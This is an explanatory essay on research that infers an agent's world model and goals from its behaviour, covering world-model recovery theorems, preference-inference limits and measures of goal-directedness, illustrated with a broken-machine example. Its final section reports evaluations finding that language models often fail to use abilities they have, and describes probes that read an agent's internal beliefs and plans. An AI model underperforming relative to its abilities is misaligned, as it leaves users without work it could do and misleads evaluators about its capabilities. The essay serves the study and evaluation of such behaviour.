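To predict an agent, an observer needs to know its goal, its model of the world and its limits, but often has only its behaviour to go on. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observer knows the world and infers the goal from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the observer knows the goal and infers the world. This is easier because the observer can give a competent agent many different goals and compare what it does.

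### Betting on repeated trials

Richens and colleagues define a bounded goal-conditioned agent by its failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n. For any goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. They make no assumptions about the agent's design or the consistency of its preferences. They prove that anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can estimate every transition probability in its world.

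Suppose the workshop has a test machine that always has fault A, and the agent can take unlimited readings of it. Each reading is correct with probability 0.8, but the observer doesn't know this. She gives the agent the goal of either pressing the left button and then getting at most r correct readings out of the next ten, or pressing the right button and then getting more than r.

A perfect agent presses the button for the more likely result. When r = 7, the probability of more than seven correct readings is 0.68, so the agent presses the right button. When r = 8, the probability of at most eight correct readings is 0.62, so it presses the left button. The observer raises r by one at a time, sees the agent switch buttons at r = 8, and estimates the instrument's reliability as 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

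The proof applies this method to every combination of a state, an action and a next state. The method works because the world is communicating and the goals have no deadline, so the agent can always get back to the same state and try again. Its best chance of success therefore depends only on the transition being tested.

An imperfect agent may change buttons in the wrong place. With δ = 0.5, it may press a button if its result is at least half as likely as the other button's. At r = 8 the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it can still press the right button and change only at r = 9. The observer would then estimate 0.9. More trials reduce this error. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate differs from it by at most

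√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action and one for its outcome, and the button uses one more overall. A depth of 11 therefore allows five trials, and a depth of 101 allows fifty.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.07 |
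| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent must have an accurate model if it maintains this relative success rate for very deep goals. Rare events are an exception. When an event's probability is 0.01, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not know whether the event can happen at all, which matters if the event is an accident.

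An agent with only immediate goals needs no world model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve on the next step, and prove that its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. For example, an agent that makes the repair for fault A because that fault is more likely will make the same repair whether the probability of fault A is 0.51 or 0.99.

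The researchers tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and longer records made them competent at deeper goals. For each record length, the researchers retrained the agent ten times on different data. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the definition for any δ below 1. Even so, a simplified version of the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. These results suggest that the method can work even when an agent fails at some goals, although one small artificial world is limited evidence.

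### What "contain" means

In the title *General agents contain world models*, "contain" means that the agent's policy holds enough information to reconstruct the world's transition rule. The theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. A huge table that listed the right button for every either-or goal would also contain a world model in this sense.

This is still more than some earlier results establish. Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows that a good controller follows a deterministic policy, under strong assumptions. A controller that always does the same thing can meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't show that a controller must contain a model of the system it controls, although many people read it that way. Theorems like Leonard Savage's show that an agent with sufficiently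 consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and a utility function. But an observer may be able to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, so a successful fit is no evidence that the agent has learned anything about its world.

The theorem recovers the actual world because it assumes that the agent succeeds in it. If we assume instead that the agent nearly maximises its chance of success according to its own model, the same method recovers that model. For example, an agent that wrongly thinks readings are right half the time changes buttons at r = 5, so the observer recovers its belief of 0.5 rather than the true 0.8.

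The method can also miss things the agent knows. An agent with an accurate model may plan badly and fail at many goals, so its choices reveal less about that model than its internal state might.

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its world than to achieve new goals in the same world. Suppose a machine's warning light and its temperature always change in the same step. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing which causes the other, and this is enough for any goal in that world. But if somebody disconnects the light, the agent needs to know which causes which. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that agents that adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

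### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Random choices make the observer's task harder. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a button succeeds half the time whatever r is, which is at least half the best possible rate. It therefore meets the standard on these goals for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about the instrument. Cifuentes's theorem requires a δ below 0.5, so that the agent has to favour the more likely result whenever the difference is large enough. Its guarantee is also weaker than the one for agents that never act at random. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error can be up to 0.12 instead of 0.07.

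The same guarantee holds when the agent cannot see the state, even if every state looks identical and the agent never finds out where it is. This is because the goals are about the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually take the required action in the required state as many times as necessary, whether or not it notices. Its only real decision is which button to press first, which requires knowing which result is likelier.

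Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and gives two conditions under which it may fail. If the goals are about what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same does not need to know the transition probabilities. The result could also fail if the agent is penalised for taking a long time, because random movement would no longer be the best policy. These conditions are normal for agents with limited resources. The agent with the broken machine has only three steps and cannot undo a wrong repair and try again. The extension is therefore correct but of little use for agents of this kind.

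Cifuentes also shows that goals combining only two alternative sequences are enough. The original proof uses goals that combine a huge number of them, one for each pattern of successes and failures. On the test machine, a perfect agent prefers trying for seven correct readings in a row (probability 0.21) to trying for one incorrect reading (0.20), but prefers trying for one incorrect reading to trying for eight correct ones in a row (0.17). From these two choices alone, the observer can work out that a reading is correct with probability between 0.797 and 0.812.

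### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent cannot meet a uniform standard at every goal depth if it is deterministic and considers only its goal and the present state. For any δ below 1, such an agent will fail the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that succeeds at one task 99 percent as often as the best agent will succeed at 230 repetitions in a row only about a tenth as often. The guarantee from Richens and colleagues is strongest for deep goals, where few real agents will meet its conditions.

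Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. On the test machine, the agent would choose between getting exactly r correct readings out of ten and getting exactly r + 1, for each r from 0 to 9. A perfect agent prefers exactly eight correct readings to seven or nine, which puts the instrument's reliability between 0.73 and 0.82. The true value of 0.8 lies in this range, so the transition passes. If the agent thought readings were right half the time, its choices would give a range of 0.45 to 0.55, and the transition would fail.

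For a transition that passes, the error is at most

1 ÷ [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) ÷ (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the new formula gives a limit of 0.037, about half the earlier limit from Richens and colleagues. But the δ term does not shrink as n grows, so in this example the earlier limit is lower for n above about 530. The new formula gives the lower limit for agents that are very reliable at goals of moderate depth.

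The main drawback of certification is that the observer needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this from a simulator or recorded data. The observer can therefore use certification to check what an agent knows, but not to learn about an unfamiliar world.

The method was tested on ten agents in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent built a model from 4,000 random steps and planned with it. For transitions that passed, the estimates became more accurate as the goals became deeper, while for the others the average error stayed high. In a maze with 625 states, a key and a door were then placed at transitions that had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that had not. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the shortest route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and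 paper. Because these agents planned with explicit models, the experiment shows that the method can find a model that is known to exist, but it doesn't test whether an agent built in another way has one.

Lu and colleagues also prove that an observer can go wrong by assuming that an agent is competent. If the agent fails at a set of goals in the real world, the observer can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, an observer who sees an agent trust a worthless instrument could conclude that the instrument works. She has to decide how much of the behaviour to attribute to the world and how much to the agent's mistakes, which is much harder when she doesn't know the agent's goal.

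### Three explanations of the same repair

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both parts from it.

Suppose an agent always repairs for fault A. Here are three explanations:

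1. A maximiser receives a reward for repairing for fault A and picks the action with the highest reward.
2. A contrarian receives a penalty for repairing for fault A and picks the action with the lowest reward.
3. An indifferent agent has no reward and repairs for fault A out of habit.

All three predict the same behaviour. In fact, any reward function fits any policy, since we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

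Researchers already knew of two milder problems. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Several rewards may also explain an agent's behaviour in one world, but watching an optimal agent in enough other worlds can rule most of them out. However, more observation does not help to separate the maximiser from the contrarian, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and can predict every action.

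They find that choosing the simplest explanation does not help if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. Given a program that describes the agent's true reward and planner, we can describe the indifferent agent by running that program to get the policy and adding a short instruction to follow the policy whatever the reward. We can describe the contrarian by adding two minus signs to the original program. These false explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the true one.

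They also conjecture that for people the true explanation is probably longer than the indifferent one, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the true explanation could be a single symbol.

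Mistakes about the goal can lead to large losses. Suppose an assistant knows everything about a person's behaviour but assumes nothing about her planner. Then, for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people could not have learned them from observation alone. An observer of an AI system also needs normative assumptions, and her conclusions depend heavily on which ones she chooses.

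For example, suppose an agent can take readings of the broken machine but always repairs for fault A immediately, without taking any. If we assume it is an ideal agent, each reading must lower its utility by more than 0.20, because it would take one if the loss were any smaller. If we assume it looks only one step ahead, we learn almost nothing about the size of this loss, because such an agent skips readings even when they don't lower its utility.

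Researchers commonly assume that people follow the logit rule, which allows for occasional random mistakes. This assumption fails when the errors are systematic, as with the one-step planner, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

Other researchers therefore model particular limits. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Suppose the workshop adds a button that takes a reading and makes the repair it indicates in one step, for the usual 0.05. A one-step planner that wants a working machine will press it, but an agent with a strong dislike of readings won't. The observer can then tell which of the two the agent is, if it must be one of them, but a contrarian could still imitate either.

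Resource-rational analysis would instead treat apparent errors as the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice for people, and it would wrongly treat human goals as much the same as evolution's. The approach is more promising for AI systems, whose computing limits are easier to measure. But the observer must still assume that the program uses its resources to pursue its goal rather than defeat it.

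### A goal plus constraints

In the blog post *Goal-directedness*, Rogers begins with the example of a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap. "The wasp wants to be in the trap" predicts its behaviour better than "the wasp wants sugar". Similarly, a weak chess player who usually loses looks like someone trying to lose. If an explanation consists only of a goal, every failure counts as evidence against that goal.

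Rogers therefore adds the agent's constraints to the explanation. The explanation starts from the observer's world model and describes how the agent's model differs, then gives the agent's goal, the limits on what it knows about its situation, and the limits on its reasoning. The default for each part is perfect rationality, and every departure from the default makes the explanation more complex. The wasp's behaviour now needs only one departure. The wasp wants to bring food back to the nest, but it overestimates its chance of getting out of the trap.

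A constraint can also explain behaviour that looks like a strange preference. Suppose sweet berries are worth 2 to an animal and poisonous ones −100, and the animal cannot tell them apart. It should avoid both if more than about one in fifty is poisonous. An observer who can see the difference might think the animal dislikes sweet berries.

Suppose the instrument shows "B" on the broken machine, and the agent makes the repair for fault A. Each part of Rogers's scheme can explain this, and a different experiment would test each explanation.

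| Part of the explanation | Why the agent repairs for A | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Its model of the world | It thinks the instrument shows the opposite of the real fault | Let it test the instrument on machines with known faults |
| Its goal | It wants a wrecked machine | Tell it the fault for certain |
| Its knowledge | It cannot make out the display | Enlarge the display |
| Its reasoning | It has not finished processing the reading | Give it another step |

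If the agent starts to make the right repair when it has another step, lack of time is a good explanation for its earlier failure. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer assumes that the agent would use extra time to pursue its goal. But this is a much weaker assumption than that the agent never makes mistakes.

Rogers conjectures that any one of the four parts can explain any behaviour if we make it complicated enough. This is already known for goals, because we can always write a reward that favours exactly what the agent did. An explanation is therefore useful only if it is simpler than the behaviour it explains.

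Rogers recognises that the scheme has a weakness, which is that a detailed description of the agent's reasoning can make the goal redundant. If the description includes the rule "repair for fault A whatever the reading", the goal no longer contributes anything. Rogers expects a range of cases between agents that depend completely on their goal and agents that ignore it, with no sharp boundary.

### Measuring goal-directedness

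MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify where an agent falls in this range. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of an agent's behaviour. One assumes the agent is pursuing a given utility function U, and the other gives every action the same probability.

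An agent could pursue U well or badly, so they consider every level of expected utility that a policy can reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this policy follows the logit rule, with probabilities proportional to e^(βU), but here β can be any number. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the agent best:

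score = max over β of E[log p_β(a)] − log(1/k)

Here a is the action the agent takes, p_β(a) is the predicted probability of that action, k is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. For several decisions, the terms for each decision are added together.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction of the mouse's move also gives probability 0.8 to the cheese's side. The average natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting left and right with equal probability gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

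The same calculation applies to an agent that knows which fault the machine has and chooses between the two repairs.

| Chance that it makes the right repair | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

An agent that wrecks every machine scores as high as one that fixes every machine, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since neither result is likely to be an accident. They also offer a signed version of the score, which is negative for agents that do worse than chance. It separates the two agents in the table, but only by assuming, as Armstrong and Mindermann say we must, that an agent which reliably produces a bad result is not trying to produce a good one.

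Doubling every utility does not change an agent's score under this measure, and the score is always 0 for a utility the agent cannot affect. When the observer doesn't know the utility function, she can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score.

This measure of goal-directedness can be badly wrong about agents with limited foresight. Suppose an agent has three plans: repair for fault A, repair for fault B, or take one reading and follow it. These are worth 0.60, 0.40 and 0.75. A one-step planner cannot look far enough ahead to consider the reading, so it always repairs for fault A. It scores 0.007 out of a possible 1.10 and appears to have almost no goal, although it chooses the best plan it can foresee. The score is low because the measure models incompetence as random error, which would not produce the second-best plan every time. If we remove the plan with the reading,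 the agent always picks the better of the two remaining plans and gets the maximum score of 0.69. A fair measurement of a limited agent's goal-directedness therefore has to include its constraints, as Rogers proposes.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a windy 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made the agent's policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching an easy target is little evidence of trying. When they searched for the best-fitting utility instead, the score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target and so looked like an agent with a narrower goal.

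The result also depends on which variables the observer measures. A deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes would reveal little. The measure cannot always separate means from ends either. If a mechanic's actions affect her pay only through whether the machine works, she will score at least as high for the goal of making the machine work as for the goal of getting paid.

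### Language models that don't use their abilities

An AI model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability but doesn't use it. METR's time horizon, for example, measures success without separating these two causes of failure. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and tries to measure it separately from ability.

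The researchers gave models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI four main tasks that combined gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. They tested the relevant abilities separately with smaller tasks, so they could compare a model's result on a main task with the result its abilities should have allowed. Most models did not make full use of their abilities on some tasks, especially when they had to gather information. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

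The same method would work on the broken machine. Suppose an agent takes readings correctly when asked and makes the right repair when told the fault. If it used these abilities well, it should score 0.76. If it instead repairs for fault A immediately whenever the task is to fix a machine, it scores 0.60, and the test would count the difference as a lack of goal-directedness.

But a one-step planner would produce the same result. It can take readings and make repairs, and its goal is a working machine, but it cannot foresee that a reading will help with the repair. Combining abilities is a separate ability, so unless the smaller tasks also test how far ahead a model can plan, a model that lacks foresight will look unmotivated. This is a particular concern for information gathering, because information usually helps only at a later step.

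*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats ability as a possible source of error. The researchers first give the agent standard tests of ability. They then change its surroundings and give it tasks with several goals, to see whether its behaviour stays directed at the goal. They also train probes, which are decoders that use the activity of the agent's neural network to read its beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for the next few steps.

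An observer can then judge an action by what the agent believes. If an agent walks into a dead end and the decoded map shows an open passage there, the agent may be pursuing its goal sensibly with a wrong map. In Rogers's terms, the observer no longer has to guess how the agent's model of the world differs from her own.

Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe, or decoder, to find an agent's world model, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the decoder or partly in both. Researchers usually check by altering the decoded belief inside the network and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. For example, if they edit the agent's internal map to show a passage as closed and the agent takes another route, the map probably guides its actions.
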